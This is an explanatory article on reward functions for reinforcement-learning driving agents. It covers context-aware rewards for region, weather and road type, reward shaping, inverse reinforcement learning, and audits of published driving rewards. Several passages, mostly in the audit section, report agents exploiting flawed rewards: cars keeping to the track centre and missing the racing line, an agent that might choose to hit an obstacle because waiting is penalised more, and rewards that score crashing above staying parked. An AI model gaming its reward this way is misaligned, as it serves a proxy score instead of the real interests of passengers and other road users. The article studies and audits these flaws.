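# Context-dependent reward functions for driving agents: region, weather and road type

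## What a driving reward function is and what counts as context

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total score. Researchers use this method, mostly in simulators, to train driving agents to keep a lane, merge, cross junctions or follow a whole route. The reward function is the formula that produces the number, and it is the agent's only measure of good driving. If the formula rewards the wrong behaviour, further training reinforces that behaviour.

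Human drivers behave differently in snow, on a highway and in a foreign country. A designer can write a context-aware reward, whose terms, weights or constants change with such conditions, or use one formula everywhere and let the agent learn how to score well in each setting. Researchers disagree about how much the objectives of driving vary, and the answer depends partly on what the reward function measures.

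### One drive, step by step

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto describes an agent that acts in a loop of discrete time steps. At each step, the agent receives a representation of the current state and chooses one of the available actions. One step later, it receives a reward, a single real number, and enters a new state. For a car with 500 metres to go along a city street, the state might include its speed, its offset from the lane centre, and the distance and relative speed of nearby vehicles. The action might be a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting.

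*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Some agents take as few as four to six numbers as input, while others use camera images or laser scans. Some choose among a handful of manoeuvres, others among as many as 190 combinations of controls, and many set steering and throttle on a continuous scale.

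The policy is the learned rule that leads from state to action: for each state, it gives every possible action a probability. Training alters the policy, normally with the reward function held fixed. The total of the rewards over the whole drive is the return, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write as

G = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_T−1, a_T−1, s_T)

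where R is the reward function, s a state, a an action and T the last step. Because traffic differs from one drive to the next, the learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, roughly the average over many drives. Most algorithms also apply a discount factor, often 0.99, which shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay. Knox and colleagues treat this as an aid to learning. For a drive with a definite end, they note, the plain sum is generally considered the correct measure.

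Because the agent maximizes total reward, it can learn to accept a low reward at one step for higher rewards later. Hard braking, for example, lowers the immediate reward but may preserve rewards from the rest of the drive.

### Terms and weights

The designer has to compress everything that matters about driving into one number. The usual device is a weighted sum, which Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, write with four categories of reward term:

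r = w_safety × r_safety + w_progress × r_progress + w_comfort × r_comfort + w_rules × r_rules

Each w is a reward weight, which sets how much its term counts against the others.

Safety terms measure collisions, or how close the car came to one. The simplest gives a fixed penalty for any collision and zero otherwise, so a slow scrape against a wall scores the same as a fast collision with a pedestrian. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) avoids this with a penalty of 1000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed at impact in metres per second. The penalty is 1,500 for a crash at 1 m/s and 36,500 for one at 6 m/s. Other designs penalise danger before any contact, for instance when the time to collision (the seconds left until two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed) drops below a threshold.

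Progress terms reward movement towards the destination, through a one-off bonus on arrival, the distance covered along the route, or speed. Comfort terms penalise strong acceleration, abrupt steering and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt). Traffic-rule terms cover lane-keeping, speed limits, right of way and red lights. Abouelazm and colleagues separate these from safety terms because the law can change with the situation. Delavari and colleagues found that collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane centre were among the most frequent terms in the CARLA papers.

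A published example shows how concrete the numbers get. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from an earlier formula that adds up the following at every step:

- the car's forward speed in metres per second
- −200 for a collision
- −10 for exceeding 8 m/s, about 29 km/h
- −1 for leaving the lane
- smaller penalties for steering angle and sideways acceleration
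- −0.1 as a constant, to discourage standing still

A car going straight at 8 m/s therefore earns 7.9 per step, while at 9 m/s it earns −1.1. The 8 m/s figure is a constant in the formula and suits a slow town street. The choice of weights also affects how the car drives. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) notes that the weight on desired speed determines how aggressive or conservative the resulting policy is.

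### A target-speed reward

One small reward function will serve as an example throughout. Its main term is

r_speed = 1 − |v − v_des| / v_des

where v is the car's speed and v_des the speed the designer wants. *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2019) uses this term for lane-change decisions, less 0.01 for each lane change. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use it too, with a sign that flips when the car drives the wrong way.

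Add a collision penalty of 10, which is Li and Okhrin's figure for hitting another vehicle (they charge 15 for a pedestrian or cyclist). Add also a jerk penalty of 0.1 × (j/2)², with j in m/s³. The squared form comes from *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021), which takes 2 m/s³ as a comfortable jerk; the weight of 0.1 is a round number for illustration. Let v_des be 50 km/h and let each step last one second. On the 500-metre street, at steady speed and without a crash, the agent collects:

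| Speed | Reward per step | Steps needed | Total, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | 0 | never arrives | 0 |
| 25 km/h | 0.5 | 72 | 36 |
| 40 km/h | 0.8 | 45 | 36 |
| 50 km/h | 1.0 | 36 | 36 |
| 60 km/h | 0.8 | 30 | 24 |
| 100 km/h | 0 | 18 | 0 |

The reward at each step is highest at the target speed and falls equally for driving slower or faster. If the target is 50, driving at 40 scores the same as driving at 60, even where 50 is the legal limit.

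The last column is less intuitive because driving below the target speed does not change the total reward over a fixed distance. A slower car earns less per step but takes proportionally more steps. Discounting favors the faster drive, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the drive at 50 km/h is worth about 30 and the drive at 25 km/h about 26. An arrival bonus discounted in the same way also favors the faster drive, as does a small penalty for every step. If the agent instead drives for a set time, 50 km/h gives a higher total even without discounting, because it earns more per step. The comparisons that follow use the reward per step.

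Suppose a car ahead stops. If the agent brakes gently, building up to 2 m/s² over one second, the jerk penalty is 0.1. If it makes an emergency stop, building up to 8 m/s² in the same second, the penalty is 1.6, and the agent also loses some speed reward while it is slow. Both penalties are small compared with the 10 for a crash, which in most set-ups also ends the drive and with it all further reward. Here the crash penalty cancels ten seconds of driving at the target speed, but it would cancel only one second if the steps lasted a tenth of a second. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with hand-set collision penalties, whose size is hard to interpret apart from the other terms.

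The formula doesn't include rain, so the speed term is 0.8 at 40 km/h whether the road is dry or wet. Only the collision and jerk terms can give the agent a reason to slow down on a wet road, and it can learn to do so only if its training included wet roads on which speed led to crashes.

### Outcomes and shaping

An outcome reward scores results, such as arrival, delay and injury. A shaping reward is an extra reward for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good results. Knox and colleagues summarise the standard textbooks' advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

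In the example, the collision penalty is an outcome reward. The target-speed term is shaping, because people want to arrive soon, unhurt and without a fine, and driving at 50 km/h is a reasonable guess at how to do that on many streets. The jerk penalty is harder to classify. A rough ride is itself a bad outcome for the passenger, but jerk is only a proxy for what the passenger feels. Knox and colleagues concede that the boundary between outcome rewards and shaping is blurred in driving, where nobody has written down the true objective.

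Designers use shaping because outcomes come late. If the only reward arrives at the end of a ten-minute drive, the agent must work out from one number which of several thousand actions helped. A reward at every step makes learning much easier, but it can also change which policy is best. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the agent from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some shaping methods guarantee policy invariance, meaning that the best policies are the same with and without the added reward. Simply adding a target-speed term to the sum doesn't guarantee this, and audits of published rewards have found a good deal of shaping that lacks the guarantee.

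A designer who relies on shaping rewards has more to adjust between conditions than one who relies on outcome rewards. A reward for arriving soon and unhurt can stay the same when it starts to rain, but a reward for driving at 50 km/h may need to change. Even with outcome rewards, someone has to decide how many minutes of delay a given reduction in the risk of injury is worth, and people in different places might decide differently.

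### Rewards inferred from drivers

A designer can infer the reward function from recorded behaviour, usually that of human drivers, instead of writing it by hand. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would score well. If drivers in the recordings regularly give up speed to keep a larger gap, the method infers a heavier weight on the gap. Traditionally the designer still chooses the terms and the method learns only the weights, although newer versions use neural networks to represent the whole reward. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to check the inferred reward without already knowing the right one. The recordings also come from particular roads and conditions, and Abouelazm and colleagues note that the method needs a diverse dataset for its results to generalise.

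### Three kinds of context

Context here means a lasting condition of the drive. The momentary positions of other road users, such as a cyclist in front of the car, are part of the state but not of the context. Abouelazm and colleagues give region, weather and driving environment (urban or highway) as the contexts on which driving depends. Contexts may differ in what people want, what the rules require, or the physics that determines which behaviour works best.

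Region mostly affects which traffic rules apply and what people want from driving. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in much of Europe this is illegal unless a sign or signal permits it. A reward term that penalizes every red light crossed would therefore be right for much of Europe but would wrongly penalize legal turns in most of the United States. Knox and colleagues add that values, preferences and driving culture may differ substantially between regions, which would change the weights even where the law is the same.

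Weather mainly changes the physics. Braking distance is roughly v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is gravity. With illustrative values of 0.7 for a dry road and 0.4 for a wet one, a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop in the dry and 25 in the wet, before counting reaction time. The best speed is therefore lower in the wet, even though avoiding a collision matters just as much. A fixed v_des does not account for this. Abouelazm and colleagues report that existing designs often fix it, typically at the speed limit, regardless of weather or traffic density.

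Road type changes the rules and the surroundings together. A highway has higher speed limits and normally no pedestrians crossing. If v_des in the example reward stays at 50 km/h there, a car driving at 120 km/h earns −0.4 per step, less than it would earn by standing still. Setting v_des to the posted limit removes much of this problem.

That repair also shows that the choice between one reward function and several is partly a choice about how to write the same thing. A reward function takes the state as its input, so a designer can include the speed limit, the region or the weather in the state and keep a single formula. Knox and colleagues mention both options for handling differences between the people a vehicle serves, either many reward functions or one that receives the context as part of what the agent observes. Under either option, designers need evidence to decide whether the terms,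 weights or constants should differ at all.

The question applies to conventional planners as well as to reinforcement learning. A conventional planner generates candidate paths, computes a cost for each and drives the one with the lowest cost, and a cost is a reward multiplied by −1. Abouelazm and colleagues say that the limitations they find in reward functions extend to the objective functions of such systems. Li and Okhrin describe a planner by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp that scores paths on criteria such as total risk and protection of the worst-off road user, and weights those criteria according to regional guidelines.

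## The argument that objectives vary, and the case for a single reward

The argument for context-aware rewards begins with the people a vehicle affects. Knox and colleagues hold that the score of a whole drive should conform to the interests of its stakeholders, who include passengers, taxi and ride-sharing companies, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents, and society at large. The weight of each group will differ between vehicles, for instance those from different manufacturers, and between contexts for the same vehicle, though the driving region is the only context they name.

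### Stakeholders and their weight

The argument amounts to a formula. Write U_i(drive) for how good a drive is for stakeholder i, and w_i(c) for the weight of that stakeholder in context c. The score of the drive is then

G_c(drive) = w_1(c) × U_1(drive) + w_2(c) × U_2(drive) + …

Suppose a car can drive down a residential street quickly or slowly. In this invented example, the quick drive is worth 10 to the passenger and −6 to the residents, and the slow drive is worth 7 and −2. In a region where residents count half as much as passengers, the quick drive scores 7 in total and the slow one 6. In a region where both groups count equally, the quick drive scores 4 and the slow one 5. The ranking reverses only because the weights differ, since the street, the law and the consequences of each drive are the same in both regions. An agent trained longer under the first region's weights would still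 never learn to choose the slow drive.

Because driving objectives vary with context, Knox and colleagues propose using either many reward functions or a single one that takes the context as input. They expect that with a single function, a policy could learn across many contexts and generalise to new ones.

They hedge these claims, saying only that ideal reward design "might require" many functions, and they don't measure how much regions differ. The passage is the same in the 2021 preprint and the 2023 journal version. They also found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves its stakeholders. In practice, designers train a policy, judge its driving by eye and consider which reward terms might have caused any bad driving. A team that wrote separate rewards for two regions would therefore have no established way to show that either was better than a shared one.

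### From region to weather and road type

Abouelazm and colleagues make the broader claim. They add weather and road type to region, and they cite Knox for all three.

The cited paper supports only the claim about region. In the journal version, Knox and colleagues mention weather once, noting in a discussion of acceptable crash risk that people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather. They mention highways and urban streets only when describing other researchers' experiments. They don't give weather or road type as a reason to change the objective. Abouelazm and colleagues also cite them for the warning that a single, all-encompassing reward function might be insufficient, but in the cited passage Knox and colleagues present a single function with context among its inputs as a workable option. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend that option themselves later in their review.

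The claim could still be right, and the review gives some reasons of its own. Researchers usually tailor a reward to one use case, such as merging or changing lanes, and Abouelazm and colleagues expect such a reward to work poorly in others. They add that the best weights may vary with the context or the manoeuvre. They propose a hybrid reward, with some terms specific to the use case and others that apply everywhere. However, they found no context-aware reward in the papers they reviewed, so they had no comparison in which one did better than a fixed reward.

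### Values, rules and physics

A reinforcement learning problem has a reward function R and a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. Changes in what people want or what the law requires alter R, at least as designers usually write it, while changes in the physics of the road alter T. Any of these changes may alter the best way to drive, so good drivers behaving differently in two places doesn't show that their objectives differ.

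Two governments could agree on every fact about a drive and still disagree about the best way to drive, because they value safety differently. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome of a drive in currency, so that the terms add up without separate weights. For deaths, they point to the value of a statistical life, the figure that governments use to price small reductions in fatal risk. The US Department of Transportation put it at $11.6 million in 2020. If an hour of delay costs $20 (an illustrative figure), an agent trained on these numbers should accept an extra hour to remove a risk of death of at least 1 in 580,000. If a government used half the DOT's figure, the agent should accept the hour only to remove a risk of at least 1 in 290,000.

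Other variation disappears with a better choice of units. Petrol and electricity prices change often, and Knox and colleagues note that a designer could account for this by re-weighting the fuel term. The weight has to change with each price if the term measures litres, but if it measures dollars, the price is an input and the formula stays the same.

Some researchers also tie values to weather and road type. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes "value-aligned operational design domains", which link an ordering of values, such as being on time and saving energy, to the road type, the weather and the passenger. Within such a domain, the vehicle can make context-dependent trade-offs or defer to the passenger or a fleet management system. These domains can represent shifting priorities, but whether people's priorities do shift when it rains is a separate question.

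A passenger who accepts a late arrival in snow may want exactly what they wanted in July and simply face worse odds. The remark about severe weather fits this reading. Knox and colleagues ask at what probability p of arriving a drive becomes as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

With illustrative values of −5 for staying parked, 10 for arriving and −10 for a crash, p is 0.25, so driving is the better choice whenever the chance of arriving is above 25%. That threshold is far too low for real driving, because it accepts a crash risk of almost 75%, but it shows how the decision works. If a storm cuts the chance of arriving from 99% to 20%, the better choice switches from driving to staying parked, even though the formula is the same.

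Rules are harder to classify, because the same term can be an objective in one state and a shaping reward in another. Knox and colleagues discuss a published reward function that rewards the agent for keeping to the right-hand lane when that lane is free. Some US states require drivers to keep right unless passing, so there the term measures compliance with the law. Elsewhere it encourages a habit the designer prefers.

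To avoid rewriting the rules for each region, a designer could try giving the agent a table of the legal penalties in force and the constant objective of avoiding them. Knox and colleagues list several difficulties with this. Penalties include fines, time lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison, with no obvious conversion between them. Counting only the penalties ignores the harm to everyone else, but adding that harm may count a collision twice. Someone also has to encode the laws and penalties of every region. A more basic objection is that an agent that treats a fine as a price will break the law whenever the time saved is worth more than the expected fine. Designers who regard the law as binding have to put the local rules into the reward or enforce them outside it.

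### Sixty metres of clear road

The physics case can be worked out exactly. Suppose a driver can see 60 metres of clear road and wants to be able to stop within it. The car travels for one second before the brakes act and then needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, so the highest safe speed v solves

v × 1 s + v²/(2μg) = 60 m

The friction values below come from *Investigating Value of Curriculum Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Ozturk, Gunel and colleagues, 2021), which simulated dry, rainy and snowy roads.

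| Road | Friction μ | Highest speed that allows a stop | Distance needed from 80 km/h | Speed at 60 m after braking from 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 86 km/h | 54 m | already stopped |
| Rain | 0.4 | 65 km/h | 85 m | 51 km/h |
| Snow | 0.28 | 56 km/h | 112 m | 61 km/h |

The goal is the same in every row. If v_des in the example reward's target-speed term is set to 80 km/h, the target is safe on the dry road but too fast in rain and snow. The agent receives 1.0 per step at 80 km/h, but only 0.82 at the safe speed in rain and 0.70 at the safe speed in snow, so the term rewards it for driving too fast on both slippery roads.

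The collision penalty of 10 gives the agent only a weak incentive to slow down in the rain. On a drive of fixed duration with one-second steps, slowing down reduces the reward by 0.18 per second. If a crash only subtracts 10, slowing down increases the total reward only when an obstacle appears at the edge of the visible road at least about once a minute. If a crash also ends a long drive, and the discount factor is 0.99, the threshold falls to about once every eight minutes. Such obstacles are much rarer on most roads, so an agent that maximises this reward will learn to drive at 80 km/h in the rain.

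A context-aware fix lowers the target speed, v_des, when the road is wet. Abouelazm and colleagues similarly suggest calculating a target speed from all the relevant factors, but warn that this might be difficult on real roads. The alternative is to keep one formula and make the collision penalty large enough. If the obstacle appears once in 100 hours of driving, and ignoring the reward lost after a crash, the penalty would have to be about 66,000 before the agent preferred 65 km/h in the rain, and about 107,000 before it preferred 56 km/h in snow. A penalty above 107,000 would give the agent a reason to choose the safe speed on both roads without a weather term.

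An unskilled agent facing a very large penalty can learn that the safest policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They treat the temporary reduction as shaping, because they think the true reward should not depend on how well the agent drives.

A single reward also needs a simulator with accurate physics. By the formula above, braking distance should nearly triple between the dry and the snowy road. In the simulator that Ozturk and colleagues used, a saloon car braking from 80 km/h stops in 80.5 metres on a dry road, 84.1 in rain and 91.0 in snow, which is only 13% farther than on the dry road. They scaled these distances to an earlier study, in which the differences were also modest. An agent trained in this simulator has much less reason to slow down than the friction values suggest. Its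 reward is the same in all three weathers and multiplies speed by a measure of how well the car follows the centre of the road, so going faster always increases the reward if the car can hold its line.

### One formula or many

Suppose a designer writes a separate reward R_c(s, a) for each context c. The designer can then define one function

R(s, c, a) = R_c(s, a)

which gives exactly the same numbers. Fixing c in the single function recovers the separate ones. If the agent observes the context, its policy is in effect a set of policies π_c, one for each context. And if the context stays constant during a drive, the expected return splits into parts:

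J(π) = Σ_c P(c) × J_c(π_c)

Here P(c) is how often context c occurs, and J_c is the expected return in that context. Each term depends only on its own π_c, so the policy that maximises the sum also maximises every term. The best driving in snow is therefore the same whether the designer keeps the snow reward in a separate file or makes it a branch of one large function.

This result describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. A neural network of limited size has to share its capacity between contexts, and those that are common or have large rewards influence its learning more. Doubling every reward in snow doesn't change the best way to drive in snow, but it shifts more of the network's capacity to snow. Scale matters even more if the agent chooses its own route. If the highway reward goes up to 2 per step and the city reward only up to 1, the agent will stay on the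 highway longer than intended, so teams that write rewards separately need to agree on a common unit.

The equivalence also fails when the agent can't tell which context it is in. Suppose a legal right turn on red earns a reward of 1 for the time saved, and an illegal one earns −10. If the turn is legal in 95% of training drives and the agent doesn't know the region, turning earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average, compared with 0 for waiting. The agent therefore learns to turn everywhere, including where it is illegal. With the region as an input, it could learn to turn only where that is legal.

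Region and road type are usually easy to supply from a map and the car's position. Friction is harder, because it may be measurable only when the car brakes. The reward can still use the true friction, since it is available in a simulator and the agent needs no reward once training ends. But the policy has to infer friction from what the car senses. Knox and colleagues flag this problem in an urban-driving reward whose target speed depends on traffic lights and obstacles. The simulator supplied this information during training, but the agent did not have it in testing. Lights and obstacles are momentary conditions, but a reward that depends on hidden friction would have the same problem.

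A set of separate rewards, one for each known country, doesn't cover a new country. A single function that takes the country's name as an input does no better, because nothing connects the new name to the old ones. One reward can be expected to let a policy extend to new contexts only if its inputs describe the context, such as the speed limit, whether drivers may turn on red, which side of the road they drive on, and how much grip the road has. Even then, a description of the law doesn't show how much local people value a quiet street.

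The remaining choice between separate reward formulas and a single one is partly about who specifies them. Separate formulas let a local regulator or engineering team change its own rules without changing anyone else's. With a single formula, somebody has to state how each weight depends on the context, which is more work but makes inconsistencies easier to find.

### Carrying a learned reward to new dynamics

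If physics were the only thing that changed between contexts, a designer could infer a reward from drivers on dry roads and reuse it in snow. This is difficult because many different rewards explain the same driving, but theorists of inverse reinforcement learning have worked out when it is possible.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues about shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r with

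r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. The best policy stays the same, because what the agent gains on entering a state it gives back on leaving. Recordings of good driving therefore can't reveal whether an inferred reward contains an addition of this kind.

A small example shows the danger. A car approaches a hidden obstacle at 80 km/h and can keep its speed or slow down. On a dry road, keeping its speed means arriving on time, for a reward of 1, and slowing down means arriving late, for a reward of 0. A crash has a reward of −10. If γ is 1 and Φ is the value of each state on the dry road, the shaped reward is 0 for keeping speed, −1 for slowing down, and 0 for every outcome, including a crash. The shaping has moved all the reward from the outcomes to the actions that lead to them.

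On the dry road, the right action still scores highest under this reward. On a wet road, keeping speed leads to a crash, but an algorithm that has stored the shaped reward as a function of state and action scores keeping speed at 0 and slowing down at −1, so the agent crashes. Under the original reward, keeping speed would have scored −10 and slowing down 0.

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. They prove that a learned reward has this property for all dynamics if it depends only on the current state and produces the right policy in training. The theorem assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state, and that the demonstrator is optimal in a version of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for randomness. It also requires the training dynamics to be decomposable, a technical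 condition that allows a function of the current state to be separated from a function of the next one.

They also state a converse, that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the shaping result they quote. If the formula keeps s′ as an explicit input, a crash on the wet road changes the shaped reward as it should, and the shaped reward still yields the best policy after the dynamics change. The narrower practical lesson is that problems arise when a reward credits an action with a benefit that belongs to its result, and restricting the reward to states is one way to prevent this.

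Fu and colleagues' algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to imitate the expert closely enough to be misclassified. The classifier contains a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), so that h can absorb the shaping and leave the reward in g. Fu and colleagues show that g equals the true reward plus a constant when the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. In experiments on small artificial problems and simulated control tasks, they report that the learned rewards still produced optimal or near-optimal behaviour under changed dynamics, where methods that ignored shaping failed.

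The state-only restriction makes driving rewards harder to write, but not impossible. Contact with another vehicle, speed and lane position are all part of the state, but a penalty for each lane change applies to an action, as do many steering penalties. To keep the example reward's jerk term, a designer would have to add recent accelerations to the state.

A second line of work addresses the ambiguity by observing the expert under more than one set of dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory, including 2024 results by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. Demonstrations under one set of dynamics identify some combinations of reward weights and leave others undetermined. The inferred reward transfers to a new setting only if the combinations that matter there overlap sufficiently with those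 already identified. Demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can remove the ambiguity. These results assume an expert who is optimal with the same kind of randomness bonus.

If no available action makes a car skid on a dry road, recordings from that road contain no information about how bad a skid is. A learner could assign a skid any weight and still explain every recorded drive. Recordings from snow would narrow the range of possible weights, because drivers there slow down to keep their grip. Recordings from a second dry road with a slightly different surface might add almost nothing.

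Villin and colleagues ask which dynamics to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain, and give a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions as an example. Their learner first requests demonstrations under each of a finite set of dynamics in turn. Once its estimate of the weights is reliable enough, it picks the dynamics expected to reveal most about the weights that remain most uncertain. It measures this by how strongly the best policy under those dynamics responds to a change in the weights.

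They measure success by the worst case. For each of the dynamics in a set, they take the best policy under the inferred reward and compare its score under the true reward with the best achievable score. After n rounds, the largest shortfall across the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of how many dynamics the set contains. The same rate holds for dynamics outside the set, apart from an error that more demonstrations can't remove. In experiments, their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward.

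The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the designer already knows, that the expert is optimal, and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. If the expert is suboptimal, the bound grows in proportion to the shortfall. These assumptions are hard to meet with human drivers in snow, because many have little practice and a driver who goes very slowly may be nervous rather than especially averse to crashes.

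The largest assumption is that every setting shares one true reward, which is the question in dispute. Villin and colleagues make this assumption and let only the dynamics vary, as do Fu and colleagues. The theorems therefore support carrying a reward from a dry road to a wet one if people want the same thing on both, but they don't support carrying it between regions whose values or laws differ. They also suggest a test. If no single reward can explain how skilled drivers behave in two settings, even after allowing for the physics, then either the drivers' objectives differ or the list of features is missing something.

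### Written rewards as evidence

Hand-designed rewards have a similar weakness. Knox and colleagues describe how a designer may adjust a formula until the agent drives well in one setting, and the formula is then used in other settings where its effects are unknown.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, respond by treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, valid for the settings the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let w̃ be the written weights, w* the true ones and M̃ the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives

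P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*)

The middle factor is high when an agent that follows the written weights in the training environment also scores well under the true weights, w*. Many candidates for w* can meet this condition, and the method retains all of them.

In the 60-metre example, a designer who tests only on dry roads writes a target speed of 80 km/h. The true objective might be to drive at 80 km/h in all conditions, or to arrive soon without hitting anything. Both lead to about the same driving on a dry road, so the written reward fits either. In snow they call for different speeds, and an agent that knows it is uncertain about the objective can choose a cautious speed that does tolerably well under both. The agent doesn't need a formula for snow, but it does need to plan with a range of possible rewards, and that range has to include the right objective.

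In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and an inference method combines them into a single reward. The designer therefore never has to find one formula that works everywhere. For driving, the designer might write target speeds of 80 km/h for a dry road, 65 for rain and 56 for snow. A single preference for being able to stop within the visible road accounts for all three targets, which no fixed target speed does, and it would also give a speed for wet leaves or gravel.

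This approach gives designers the convenience of separate rewards while keeping a single underlying objective, and it works to the extent that such an objective exists. In the residential street example, the physics and the law are the same in both regions, but one region's designer would write a reward that favours the quick drive and the other's would write one that favours the slow drive. Combining the two rewards would produce a compromise between the regions' weights, which might suit neither region. To avoid that, the inferred weights would have to depend on the region.

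## What audits of published reward functions found

Two groups of researchers have reviewed published driving reward functions term by term. Knox and colleagues looked mainly for errors that would apply on any road, while Abouelazm and colleagues also looked for rewards that adapt to context.

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They included every paper they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and added some from venues that specialise in automated driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, usually writing to the researchers for constants and settings the papers had left out.

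### Eight checks

The audit consists of eight "sanity checks", most of which need only the formula and some arithmetic.

| What the check looks for | Result |
|---|---|
| Shaping with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers clearly use shaping, 2 more arguably do |
| Two drives ranked the opposite way from how people would rank them | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash halfway above staying parked |
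| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 accept more frequent crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Loopholes that an agent learns to exploit | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Outcomes missing from the reward | Not counted |
| The same outcome counted twice | Not counted |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 groups that described their process |
| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

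Knox and colleagues treat failure on any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward, and failure on the last four as a warning.

The shaping terms include rewards for staying near the lane centre, overtaking and steering straight. None of the eight shaped rewards studied in detail came with a separate statement of the true objective or an argument that the shaping was harmless. Only Jaritz and colleagues (2018), who trained cars in a racing game, discussed the side effects. Their cars kept to the middle of the track because the reward favoured it, and so missed the best racing line, which is the mild loophole in the table.

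Shaping is also the part of a fixed reward most likely to cause problems when the road type changes. The reward functions in two of the papers penalise any overlap with the opposite lane. This is harmless on a divided highway, but on a narrow street it can discourage the agent from taking the only way past a parked van.

### Parked, crashed or arrived

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assume that everyone affected would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the higher score to the drive that ended in a crash.

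The reward function published with the CARLA simulator by Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017) can score a car that crashes higher than one that stays parked. It adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and subtracts 2 for moving fully into the other lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves into the other lane and crashes halfway scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

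Penalties for delay can produce the same result. Wang and colleagues (2020) penalise the gap between actual and desired speed, so a car that stays parked until the time limit scores about −3,711, while one that crashes halfway scores about 175. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that an agent stuck behind an obstacle might then choose to hit it, because waiting brings a larger penalty than the collision.

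All nine rewards score a completed drive highest. In most of these set-ups a crash ends the drive, so the agent loses the reward for the rest of the route. The roundabout agent of Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) gets 1,225 for arriving and about 602 for crashing halfway. Nearly all of the difference is lost driving reward, and the collision penalty is only 10. An agent that can finish the route therefore has good reason to do so, but the rewards rank outcomes wrongly when finishing is unlikely and the sensible choice is not to drive.

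Of the nine rewards, only the two without shaping rank the drives correctly. Nine is a small sample, but a plausible explanation is that shaped rewards usually give the agent a bonus at every step for moving, and by the halfway point these bonuses add up to more than the collision penalty.

### Kilometres per collision

A reward can pass this test and still accept far too many crashes. The third check asks how often the car may crash before the reward scores driving no higher than staying parked. It uses the indifference equation from the previous section, with p as the probability of arriving. Rearranged, the equation gives the number of completed drives per crash:

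p / (1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrive) − G(parked))

Each crash also adds half a route, because the car got halfway. The distance per collision is therefore

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

Isele and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to cross junctions, with a reward of −0.01 per 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds. Crossing safely then scores 0.8, crashing halfway −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit −1. Compared with waiting, a safe crossing gains 1.8 and a crash loses 9.1, so the gains and losses balance at about 5 safe crossings per crash (9.1 / 1.8), or one collision every 0.11 km. An agent that crashes slightly less often than that scores higher on average by crossing than by waiting.

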